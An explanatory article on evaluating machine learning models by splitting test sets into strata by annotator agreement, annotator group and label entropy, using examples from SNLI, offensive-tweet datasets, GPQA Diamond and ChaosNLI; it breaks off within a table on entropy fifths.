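# Splitting a test set by annotator agreement, annotator group and item difficulty

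## What a single test score hides

Researchers evaluate a machine learning model on a test set, a collection of items such as comments, pairs of sentences or images. People called annotators give each item a label, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", and the agreed label is treated as the right answer. The result is usually a single number, the share of items on which the model's label matches the agreed one.

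When several annotators have labelled every item, an evaluator can get more than a single score from the same test. The evaluator can score the model separately on items the annotators agreed on and items they disagreed on, against the labels of different groups of annotators, or on easy and hard items. A stratum (plural strata) is a part of the test set that an evaluator marks off by a stated rule and scores separately. Splitting takes little extra work because it needs no new items or model runs, and it is most useful in tasks such as hate speech detection, where careful people give different answers.

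### From five votes to one score

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a labelling procedure that is still typical. Each item is a pair of sentences, and annotators decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The person who wrote the second sentence and four other annotators each chose a label. If at least three of the five chose the same one, it became the gold label, which counts as the correct answer. The experiments excluded the roughly 2% of pairs that had no majority label.

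All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. In one of these, the first sentence describes a soccer game with several male players, the second describes men playing a sport, and all five annotators chose entailment. Annotators disagreed on another pair, in which the first sentence describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella and the second describes a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. Three chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. A model scores one point for matching the gold label on either pair. It scores nothing for answering "entailment" on the second pair, even though one of the five annotators gave that answer. The shares of the vote (here 60%, 20% and 20%) are the item's label distribution, and the gold label records only the most common label.

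A larger successor, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), kept the three-of-five rule and states that items without a majority "should not be used in standard evaluations". The score therefore leaves out the most disputed items but counts those with a bare three-of-five majority in full.

Majority voting discards more dissent in some test sets than in others. For the safety benchmark in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts labelled each response from a language model, and the majority label became the gold standard. All three agreed in 97.88% of cases, so the vote discarded very little dissent. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten annotators check each sampled item against a label that a language model had assigned. On model responses, 72.6% of the individual votes matched that label. Taking the majority of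 the same ten votes on each item raised the match to 82.7%, even with 5–5 ties counted as misses.

### Why annotators disagree

A label that loses the vote may be a mistake, or it may be a good answer that would have become the gold label with two more votes. Papers classify the causes of disagreement in different ways, but three causes matter most when interpreting a test score.

Annotators make mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators explain every label they gave and then, at least a month later, judge all the explanations, including their own. In one item, the first sentence is that there was little effort to convert the local people despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second is that the Jesuits helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One had also chosen entailment, with an explanation unrelated to Jesuits,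 but rejected it on the second reading.

Some items lack the information that annotators need to judge them. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) give the example of the tweet "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:", cut off from the thread it introduced. Even a careful annotator can't tell from the tweet alone whether the farce was offensive. Vague instructions also make annotators disagree. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Berlin decided", where "Berlin" may be a place or an organisation if the guidelines never mention governments. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the two cases because the tweet needs more context or removal, while "Berlin" needs better instructions.

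Annotators also disagree because they hold different views. Khurana and colleagues point out that everyone understands the sentence "I hate boomers", yet annotators can disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) notes that if 40% of Arabic speakers find a statement offensive and 60% do not, a gold label of "not hate speech" erases a real division among the speakers.

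The frequency of each cause is hard to estimate because it depends on the task and on who classifies the disagreements. In a study by Sandri and colleagues, a linguist examined 2,574 tweets on which at least one of five annotators had dissented. The linguist attributed the disagreement mainly to the annotators' own views in 1,699 tweets, ambiguous wording such as sarcasm in 503, missing information in 360 and carelessness in only 12. Carelessness is probably more common in crowd work generally, because the dataset's creators had already screened out poor annotators. The classification also required judgement, since about 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause and a second linguist agreed only moderately with the first.

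Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead let annotators judge their own labels, and annotators rejected at least one of them on 188 of 500 items. Those items came from a pool already known for disagreement, so the rate would be lower in an ordinary test set, but 188 in 500 is far higher than 12 in 2,574. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, some annotators who had answered differently later decided that both answers were right. Annotators had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the project corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, every question reached at least 72%, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

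A vote count alone does not show why annotators disagreed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and momentary slips. For example, an annotator slips by marking "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another. Detecting this requires a second label from the same annotator on the same item, which most test sets do not have. Slips are not rare. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

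### Three ways to split, and the data they need

Splitting by agreement groups items by vote count, such as 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 among five annotators. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) used agreement levels to examine how far the high scores in an offensive-language competition depended on tweets that annotators found clear. Splitting by annotator group can keep every item but change the answer key to the labels of people who share a characteristic or, as in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), tend to label alike. Splitting by item difficulty ranks items by how likely people or models are to get them wrong, often using a score such as label entropy, which measures how spread out the votes on an item are.

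Whichever split an evaluator has in mind, the thing to ask for is every individual label. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels at which builders publish their labels:

| What the dataset contains | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Gold labels only | Compute the total; no agreement tiers and no annotator groups |
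| Label distributions | Form agreement tiers, if the number of votes is known, and compute label entropy |
| Individual labels with anonymous annotator identifiers | Also remove a careless annotator, and group annotators who label alike |
| The same, with facts about each annotator | Also group annotators by age, gender, politics or expertise |

Splitting by annotator group requires annotator identifiers, because they show which labels came from the same person. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, note that many datasets never release them.

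Annotator identifiers can reveal substantial disagreement with the majority label. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a dataset of emotions, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3 on the label "disgust". A model that matched the majority labels perfectly would still disagree, much of the time, with about a third of the annotators.

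### Two models with almost the same total

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 comments, and five annotators have marked each one as offensive or not. They agree 5–0 on 600 comments, split 4–1 on 250 and 3–2 on 150. Comments in the 3–2 tier are contested items, meaning the annotators divided nearly evenly on them. An evaluator scores two models against the gold labels.

| Agreement tier | Comments | Model A score | Model B score | A correct | B correct |
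|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 570 | 552 |
| 4–1 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 200 | 210 |
| 3–2 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 90 | 102 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.860 | 0.864 | 860 | 864 |

The total is a weighted average of the tier scores, in which each tier's weight is its share of the comments:

total = 0.60 × (5–0 score) + 0.25 × (4–1 score) + 0.15 × (3–2 score)

For model A this gives 0.570 + 0.200 + 0.090 = 0.860, and for model B 0.552 + 0.210 + 0.102 = 0.864. On the totals alone the two models look interchangeable, since they differ by only four comments in a thousand. The difference is small because A's lead of 18 comments where the annotators were unanimous nearly cancels B's lead of 22 where they were not.

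They cancel only because of the mix of comments. If the builders had dropped the contested items as too unreliable to score, A would have 770 right out of 850 (0.906) and B 762 (0.896), and the order would reverse without any change in either model. Someone who wants to filter flagrant abuse has reason to prefer A, while someone who wants help with borderline comments might prefer B, although being "right" on a 3–2 comment means siding with three people against two. Across the whole test set, 4,450 of the 5,000 votes match the gold labels, or 89%, the same figure Bowman and colleagues reported for their sentence pairs. The other 550 votes have no effect on either model's total.

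Something close to this happens with real models. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each comment's dialect judge whether it was sexist. They compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model prompted with a definition and examples, with smaller Arabic models trained on the labels. On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799 and AraBERT, one of the smaller models, had 0.771. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the sexist and non-sexist classes equal weight. With one final decision per comment, the gap shrank to 0.023, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

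GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models were wrong on 30–45% of the comments that split the annotators 2–1, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones, but they erred in opposite directions. When only one of three annotators saw sexism, GPT-5.6 Terra called the comment sexist 51–59% of the time. When two of three saw it, the smaller models missed it in 31–56% of cases. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged a good deal of religious advice about women's dress that the annotators had mostly let pass, while the smaller models let through more implicit sexism. Pooling all the 2–1 comments would blur this difference by mixing comments that the majority called sexist with comments that it did not, so the split has to keep the direction of the vote as well as its size.

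### The case for one total

A single score is still useful. It is simple, and two papers that report it on the same test set have used the same items and the same answer key. Strata are harder to compare because their definitions can differ. Bazaid and Zubiaga call every non-unanimous comment contested, whereas in the invented example only the 3–2 comments are contested.

A single total also leaves developers less room to choose a flattering result. In the invented example, A's developers could truthfully advertise the 5–0 tier and B's the 3–2 tier, and they would be more tempted to do so if they could choose the split after seeing the scores. Shared tests arose partly from this kind of distrust. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised most of its speech and language research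 around common tasks with formal scoring from 1987. This approach began as a guard against fraud and turned out to be a very good way for researchers to communicate. Even with a single score, developers can still tune a model to a public test set or train it on the answers.

Such tests have a strong record, at least for ranking models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the order of models on ImageNet, the image test set behind much of the progress of the 2010s, carries over well to other datasets, although the scores do not. It adds that rankings are not as stable on newer tests that average many tasks into one ranking of language models.

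Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a fixed number of noisy labels, the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers (models that choose between two labels) is to label more items once each rather than fewer items several times. In the invented example, the 5,000 votes would then cover 5,000 comments. This is good advice for tasks with a right answer that annotators sometimes miss, but it is less persuasive for "I hate boomers", where the dissenting label may not be noise. With only one label per comment, nobody can later find out which comments people would have disagreed about.

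## Splitting items by how far annotators agree

An agreement tier, such as the 3–2 comments in the invented example, is a stratum defined by the vote count. The evaluator scores every tier against the majority label, using the same answer key as for the overall score. The scoring takes a few lines of code. Most of the work and most of the possible mistakes come earlier, when the evaluator collects the votes and sorts the items.

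### Collecting the votes

Every item needs the same number of labels, because a small group reaches unanimity more easily than a large one. If 80% of people would call a comment offensive, three annotators drawn at random will all agree about it 52% of the time, but five will all agree only 33% of the time. If an evaluator mixes items that have three labels with items that have five, some will end up in the unanimous tier only because fewer people labeled them.

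An odd number of annotators rules out ties between two labels, but with more labels, some items can still end up without a majority. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students whether an AI agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 short scenarios. The students gave three different answers in seven scenarios, which Pochampally left out of the agreement scores.

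Annotators also need settled instructions, because vague ones create disagreement that has little to do with the items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) separately classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules. On one task their agreement was about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, labelled the same texts again and reached 0.64. Some of that gain may come from practice, since they wrote the new rules and had seen the texts before. Even so, if an evaluator skips the pilot round, the 3–2 tier may mostly reflect bad instructions.

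Careless annotators cause a similar problem, since one random click turns a 5–0 item into a 4–1 item. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli and colleagues screened crowd workers with tweets that three expert linguists had labelled identically. They hid one of these tweets in every batch of five. If a worker got it wrong, they discarded the worker's labels for that batch, and if a worker got fewer than 70% of these tweets right, they discarded all of that worker's labels. They then dropped any tweet left with fewer than five labels.

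The experts had agreed on every check tweet, so the checks caught inattentive workers without penalising anyone for an unusual view of a borderline tweet. If the team had instead removed workers who often disagreed with the majority, it would also have removed honest dissenters, and the remaining votes would have shown more agreement than there was.

### Sorting items into tiers

With two labels and five votes per item, an evaluator needs only the vote count. Label entropy takes just three values in that case, one per tier, so it produces the same split. Finer measures become useful when there are many more votes, as in ChaosNLI with its hundred labels per sentence pair, or more possible answers. With three labels, for example, the winning label gets three votes in both a 3–2 and a 3–1–1 vote, but the second is more scattered.

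When annotators rate items on a scale, the variance of the ratings is a better measure of disagreement than a vote count, which doesn't reflect that a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses vote counts where five raters picked an option and variance where they gave a rating.

How many tiers to keep depends on whether a single dissenting vote is likely to be a slip or a real difference in judgment. If each of five annotators independently mislabels 5% of clear items, about 20% of those items will split 4–1 and only 2% will split 3–2. The 4–1 tier therefore mixes clear items that one annotator mislabeled with items that people see differently, while far fewer clear items end up in the 3–2 tier. Merging the two tiers loses this distinction, so evaluators should merge them only when the 3–2 tier is too small to score.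 With three annotators, the only tiers are 3–0 and 2–1, so there are no separate disagreement tiers to keep or merge, and at the same error rate about 14% of clear items fall into the 2–1 tier.

Contested items are usually scarce. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the tweets in their original pool would split 3–2. They oversampled these tweets, which make up 28% of the finished dataset, so an overall score on it no longer estimates performance on ordinary tweets. An evaluator who oversamples should also publish the natural shares so that readers can reweight the tiers. Keeping the natural mix gives a realistic overall score without reweighting, but the score on the contested tier is less precise because it has fewer items.

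The last check before scoring is the mix of labels, which tends to shift from tier to tier. In the same dataset, 19% of the 5–0 tweets are offensive, against 35% of the 4–1 tweets and 45% of the 3–2 tweets. A classifier that tends to predict "offensive" will look worse on the 5–0 tier and better on the 3–2 tier because of this shift alone. The evaluator can draw equal numbers of each label within every tier, which discards some items, or keep all the items and report the class shares next to the scores.

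### The experiment on offensive tweets

*Agreeing to Disagree* is the founding experiment for this kind of split. It used 400,000 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. To find contested tweets before paying annotators to label any, Leonardelli and colleagues trained five versions of BERT, a language model, as classifiers on slightly different samples of an older abuse dataset. All five classifiers gave the same label to about 92% of the tweets.

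The team took equal numbers of tweets from the classifiers' 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 groups and sent them to crowd workers in the United States. The classifiers' agreement correlated with the workers' at 0.51, which made it a moderately good way of finding disagreement. Of the 10,753 tweets that ended up with five human votes, workers were unanimous on 42%, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%.

The team first cut the tiers to equal size. Each had 900 training tweets, 300 per topic, half offensive and half not. The test tweets followed the same design. The team then trained BERT on different tiers and measured its F1 on each tier of the test set. F1 falls when a classifier flags harmless tweets or misses offensive ones.

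| Training tweets | F1 on 5–0 | F1 on 4–1 | F1 on 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 and 4–1 (1,800 tweets) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 5–0 only (900 tweets) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 only (900 tweets) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

The top row has the best result for every tier, and the drop from the second tier to the third is twice the drop from the first to the second. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced tier, so 0.574 on contested tweets is a weak result.

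The classifier is unlikely to have done badly on contested tweets just because it had not trained on any. As the bottom row shows, training on contested tweets gave 0.567 on the contested tier, barely above the 0.552 from the same number of unanimous tweets, and made the classifier much worse on the clear ones. The contested labels did contain some useful information, since the classifier got worse when the team replaced them with random ones.

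Contested tweets also differ from the others in content. Leonardelli and colleagues read through them and found many that referred to an earlier tweet the annotators could not see, as well as outbursts of anger at nobody in particular and many rhetorical questions. A low score on this tier may partly reflect a model's difficulty with rhetorical questions, which an evaluator can find out only by reading the items.

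### Rescoring a competition

Most of the English entries in OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive tweets, scored above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues had reached only about 0.75 on their own balanced data, and they suspected that the competition's test set contained few tweets that annotators would disagree on. They drew a random 30% of the set, 1,173 tweets, and had five crowd workers label each one under the same quality checks. Their only change to the guidelines was to tell workers to count profanity as offensive, because the competition did. The workers' majority label differed from the official label on only 75 tweets.

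The team then used the votes to score the competitors' systems separately on each tier. The averages below cover the 81 of 85 submissions that scored above 0.75 in the competition.

| Agreement tier | Tweets | Share of sample | Offensive | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 887 | 76% | 15% | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 173 | 15% | 61% | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 113 | 10% | 52% | 0.656 |

Three quarters of the tweets sit in the top row, so the competition's headline scores mostly reflect performance there. A rough calculation gives an idea of the effect. If one weights the three averages by the competition's own mix of tiers, the result is about 0.88. With the mix in Leonardelli and colleagues' dataset it is 0.81, for exactly the same systems. (F1 does not average as neatly as accuracy does, so these are approximations.)

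The mix of labels differs across these tiers, which could explain some of the difference between rows. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the balanced experiment produced the same order and a drop of similar size.

The competition's test set may have few contested tweets because ordinary Twitter has few, rather than because the organisers picked easy ones. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that annotators would be unanimous on about 69% of their own pool of 400,000 tweets, split 4–1 on 19% and split 3–2 on 12%, which is close to the competition's mix. If the test set does resemble ordinary Twitter, a score above 0.90 is a reasonable forecast of how a system does on tweets in general. The score gives very little information about how the system does on contested tweets, where a moderator presumably most wants help.

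### Language models on the same tweets

In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language models on all 10,753 tweets without giving them any training examples. The six commercial models averaged 88% accuracy on unanimous tweets, 72% on 4–1 tweets and 57% on 3–2 tweets. The six open models were one to three points lower in each tier. A larger model helped mainly where annotators agreed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion version by more than ten F1 points on the unanimous tweets and by three on the contested ones.

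These models are old, but their results are good practice for reading tier scores. The table shows GPT-4o next to two reference points calculated from the vote counts alone.

| Agreement tier | GPT-4o accuracy | Accuracy of one of the five annotators | GPT-4o F1 | F1 from always answering "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 94% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 4–1 | 81% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 3–2 | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.62 |

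GPT-4o has the highest F1 of the twelve models on the unanimous tweets but the lowest on the contested ones, where it scores below a program that always answers "offensive". Yet its accuracy on the contested tweets is the second best of the twelve, so reading only F1 would mislead someone about how well it handles hard cases.

This is because most of the other models label far more tweets offensive, which tends to give a high F1 in a tier where nearly half the tweets are offensive. On contested tweets that the majority had labelled not offensive, the models were right only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues did not balance the classes within tiers, so F1 scores are not comparable across tiers. Their accuracy figures are somewhat safer to compare, though the class mix affects those too.

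An annotator picked at random from the five matches the majority on every 5–0 tweet, 80% of the 4–1 tweets and 60% of the 3–2 tweets, because of how the tiers are defined. A model that answered exactly like a typical annotator would therefore show the same drop in the accuracy columns. GPT-4o's 60% on contested tweets matches a typical annotator's score, so its clearest shortfall is the 6% of unanimous tweets that it got wrong.

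Lu and colleagues conclude that language models struggle with low-agreement tweets, but the falling accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They have better evidence that the models are overconfident. When they ran each model at several randomness settings, it gave nearly the same answers each time, even to tweets that had split the annotators 3–2.

### Separating the tier from the answer key

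The comparison with a single annotator overstates the annotator's accuracy, because the annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. A sixth person would probably do worse in every tier. Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem by using different coders to sort the texts and to score the models. For each text, they set aside one of the three coders and called the text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. They then scored 13 language models against the third coder, repeated this for each coder, and averaged the results.

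The gap between clear and ambiguous texts remained when the tasks were split by how consistent the coders were with one another. In the seven tasks with more consistent coders, the models agreed with the held-out coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, they agreed on 81% and 65%.

This procedure changes the clear tier more than the ambiguous one. On a clear text, the held-out coder can disagree with the other two, so a human no longer scores 100% by definition. On an ambiguous text with a yes-or-no question, the held-out coder has to agree with one of the other two, so the models are still scored against the label of a 2–1 majority. An evaluator with five votes per item has more flexibility and can use four to set the tier and the fifth as the answer.

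### Whether the split changes the verdict

Higher human agreement also goes with higher model scores outside offensive language. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional writers to produce dialogues and had language models write alternative versions of individual turns. Five annotators rated how closely each alternative matched the original. The researchers then asked a language model to judge whether the two versions contained the same information.

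When the judge answered yes or no, its agreement with the annotators' winning score was 0.755 where only two of the five annotators had chosen that score, 0.80 where three or four had, and 0.93 where all five had. Two votes can win when there are more than two ratings to choose from. For a judge that rated on a five-point scale, the corresponding figures were 0.34, 0.38 and 0.63. The yes-or-no judge's higher agreement doesn't necessarily make it better, because there are fewer ways to disagree when a question has only two answers.

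Readers also need to know whether tiers overlap. Subasic and colleagues define a majority as three or four votes out of five in their main text, but as more than half in an appendix. The second definition would include the unanimous items and raise the majority score.

Scores can drop from one agreement tier to the next without changing which model someone would choose. In Pochampally's test of when AI agents should ask before acting, ten recent models matched the students' majority on 61–84% of the 79 unanimous scenarios and on 39–62% of the 70 scenarios that split 2–1. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came first and GPT-OSS-20B last in both tiers, and only a few models in the middle swapped places, so the total score would have been enough for someone who wanted only a ranking.

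The split is more useful when the items with the highest agreement have become too easy. In one task of *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, all five raters agreed on 68% of the items and four of the five agreed on the rest. Many models scored close to the ceiling on the unanimous items, and the differences among strong models came mainly from the 4–1 items. An overall score would have diluted those differences because most strong models already did well on about two thirds of the test.

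### Testing only the items people agree on

Test set builders who distrust their labels sometimes keep only the items with the highest annotator agreement. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, has a subset based on consensus among physicians. This filtering makes the answer key more reliable, but the remaining items are also easier.

Tarride, Faine and colleagues (2023) measured this side effect in their own data in *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations*. Eighty-seven people had transcribed 24,105 lines from the council minutes of Belfort, a French town, written between 1790 and 1946. The team limited the test set to the 2,830 lines that two people had transcribed identically. Lines on which the two versions differed in fewer than 5% of characters went into a validation set, for tuning. The remaining lines, including the many that only one person had transcribed, became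 training data.

A model normally does better on the material it trained on, but this one got 8.74% of characters wrong on the training lines and only 5.57% on the test lines. The test set was full of easy lines, because two people tend to produce identical transcriptions when a line is short and the handwriting is legible. When the team divided the lines at random and trained another model, the usual pattern returned, with 5.89% of characters wrong on the training lines and 10.54% on the test lines.

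The true error rate is probably between 5.57% and 10.54%. People transcribed some lines in the random test set wrongly, so a model's correct readings of those lines count as errors. Wrong transcriptions also inflate the 8.74% error rate on the first set of training lines, which contained most of the doubtful transcriptions. Tarride and colleagues accept that neither split gives a precise answer. The agreed lines have reliable transcriptions but are an unrepresentative sample of handwriting, while the random lines are representative but less reliably transcribed.

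### GPQA Diamond

A builder can also use agreement to make a test harder, by bringing in a second group of people. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which Rein and colleagues designed so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Its best-known subset, Diamond, has 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified for Diamond if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it answered wrongly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same requirement for the experts.

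The two experts' independent agreement with the question writer is evidence that the answer is right, and the non-experts' failure despite half an hour or more with the web is evidence that the question takes real knowledge. Diamond, often called the hardest part of GPQA, is the hardest for non-experts but may not be for experts, because the rule also removed every question that one of the two experts missed. Some of those questions must have been flawed, but others may have been sound and very difficult.

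Selecting questions this way also makes human baselines easy to misread. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on GPQA as a whole. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, lists the same two numbers for the 198 Diamond questions. On those questions, the two checking experts scored 100% by definition, and the non-experts presumably did worse than 34%. A score of 70% on Diamond therefore doesn't show that a model beats experts.

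Two experts can also agree on a wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* ranks 19,164 benchmark questions by how strongly the pattern of model answers suggests that the answer key is wrong. Six of the 165 GPQA questions in the analysis were among the 874 most suspect, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The paper attributes these six to stronger models choosing a tempting wrong option of the kind that GPQA's writers had planted for non-experts, but a few wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

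When GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, an error or two in the answer key would hardly have mattered. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) now describes the benchmark as "clearly saturated". The best score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which is about seven questions missed. A one-point gap between two leading models is only two questions, so two errors in the key would be enough to produce it.

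## Splitting items by label entropy and other measures of difficulty

With a hundred annotators or several possible labels, there are too many possible vote counts to give each its own agreement tier, so an evaluator needs a single number to rank the items, usually label entropy. Papers often treat high entropy as a sign of difficulty, but other measures of difficulty can rank the same items quite differently.

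### Calculating label entropy

If p is the share of annotators who chose a given label, an item's label entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the labels, and a label that nobody chose adds nothing. When annotators split 4–1 on an item, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The larger share contributes 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26 and the smaller one 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46, for a total of 0.72 bits. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes are spread evenly, at 1 bit for two labels and 1.585 bits for three.

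| Five votes | Share of the top label | Label entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 40% | 1.52 |

With two labels and a fixed number of votes, entropy ranks items in the same order as the vote count but spaces them differently. With five votes per item, the first dissenting vote adds 0.72 bits and the second adds 0.25, so an evaluator who splits the items at 0.5 bits puts the 4–1 and 3–2 items in the same stratum. For the same reason, the average entropy of a test set depends heavily on how many items have any dissent.

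With three labels, entropy also depends on how the dissenting votes are spread, so it can rank items in an order that an evaluator doesn't want. An item that splits a hundred annotators 60–20–20 has a higher entropy (1.37 bits) than one that splits them 50–50 (1 bit), even though only the first has a majority label. The share of the top label is a better guide to how secure the gold label is. Entropy is more useful for finding items that people read in several ways.

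Entropy values from different papers can't be compared directly if the papers use different logarithm bases. An even two-way split has an entropy of 1 in base 2 but 0.69 with natural logarithms, which some papers use. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) gives both the base and the maximum next to its entropy values, which is enough to prevent a misreading.

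### What five votes miss

A small sample of votes makes people look more united than they are. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a comment, so that the true entropy is 1. Five people drawn at random will split 3–2 in 62.5% of draws, 4–1 in 31.25% and 5–0 in 6.25%. All three splits have an entropy below 1, and the average entropy across draws is 0.83. If the public divides 80–20, the true entropy is 0.72, but five votes give 0.55 on average.

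A standard approximation puts the average shortfall at (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of labels that people use and n is the number of votes. For two labels, this is about 0.14 bits with five votes and less than 0.01 with a hundred. An evaluator can add the shortfall back when comparing the average entropy of datasets that have different numbers of votes. The correction doesn't help sort individual items that have the same n and K, because it raises their entropies by the same amount. Only more votes can move such an item out of the wrong stratum.

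### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected a hundred new labels for each of 4,645 existing test items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has three parts. Two come from SNLI and MNLI, collections of sentence pairs labeled through a five-vote procedure. The third comes from αNLI, in which annotators see the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains what happened in between.

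| Part | Items | Labels to choose from | Which items | Old label differs from new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 3 | Those with a bare three-of-five majority | 25% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 3 | Those with a bare three-of-five majority | 32% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 2 | The whole development set | 11% |

Nie and colleagues could not screen annotators by how often they agreed with others, because the study was meant to measure disagreement. They first looked for items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators agreed, then hid these among the real items as checks, so that about one item in ten was a check. They blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of the checks right. The work took about a month. Annotators earned up to 50 cents for labeling ten items, which comes to at most $5 for the 100 labels on each item, or about $23,000 for all 464,500 labels.

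The last column of the table shows the best-known result. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, so that became the gold label. Of the hundred new annotators, 93 chose neutral and seven chose entailment.

The rates of 25% and 32% apply only to items that already had a bare majority. The changed items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. Those figures are minimums, because nobody relabelled the remaining items.

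Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because five votes is a small sample. But if 7% of people think the headphones pair is entailment, at least three out of five annotators will choose that label only about three times in a thousand. That can happen in a set of 10,000 pairs, but the old and new annotators may also have applied different standards. On MNLI, the majority tended to shift from neutral to entailment, and a shift in one direction suggests that standards differed in addition to any effect of chance. In SNLI, the person who wrote the second sentence also cast one of the five original votes.

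The team also collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of these pairs was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the bare-majority pairs, so the original five votes had been enough to put the two groups in the right order. The 0.31 could come from slips rather than different views. Annotators got about 92% of the clear check items right once they had settled in, and an 8% rate of slips can produce an entropy of 0.4. With this many votes, hardly any item will score exactly zero, so an evaluator should make the lowest stratum wide enough to allow for slips.

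### Model accuracy at each level of entropy

To see how disagreement relates to accuracy, Nie and colleagues divided the items into five groups of roughly equal size, using one set of cut points for αNLI and another for SNLI and MNLI together. αNLI has only two labels, so each of its cut points corresponds to a particular split of the hundred votes.

| Fifth of the items | Entropy, SNLI and MNLI | Entropy, αNLI | Votes, αNLI |
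|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0–0.663 | 0–0.141 | 100–0 to 98–2 |
| Second | 0.663–0.912 | 0.141–0.242 | 98–2 to 96–4 |
| Third | 0.912–1.045 | 0.242–0.436 | 96–4 to 91–9 |
| Fourth | 1.045–1.206 | 0.436–0.760 | 91–9 to 78–22 |
| Highest | 1.206–1.584 | 0.760–1 | 78–22 to 50–50 |

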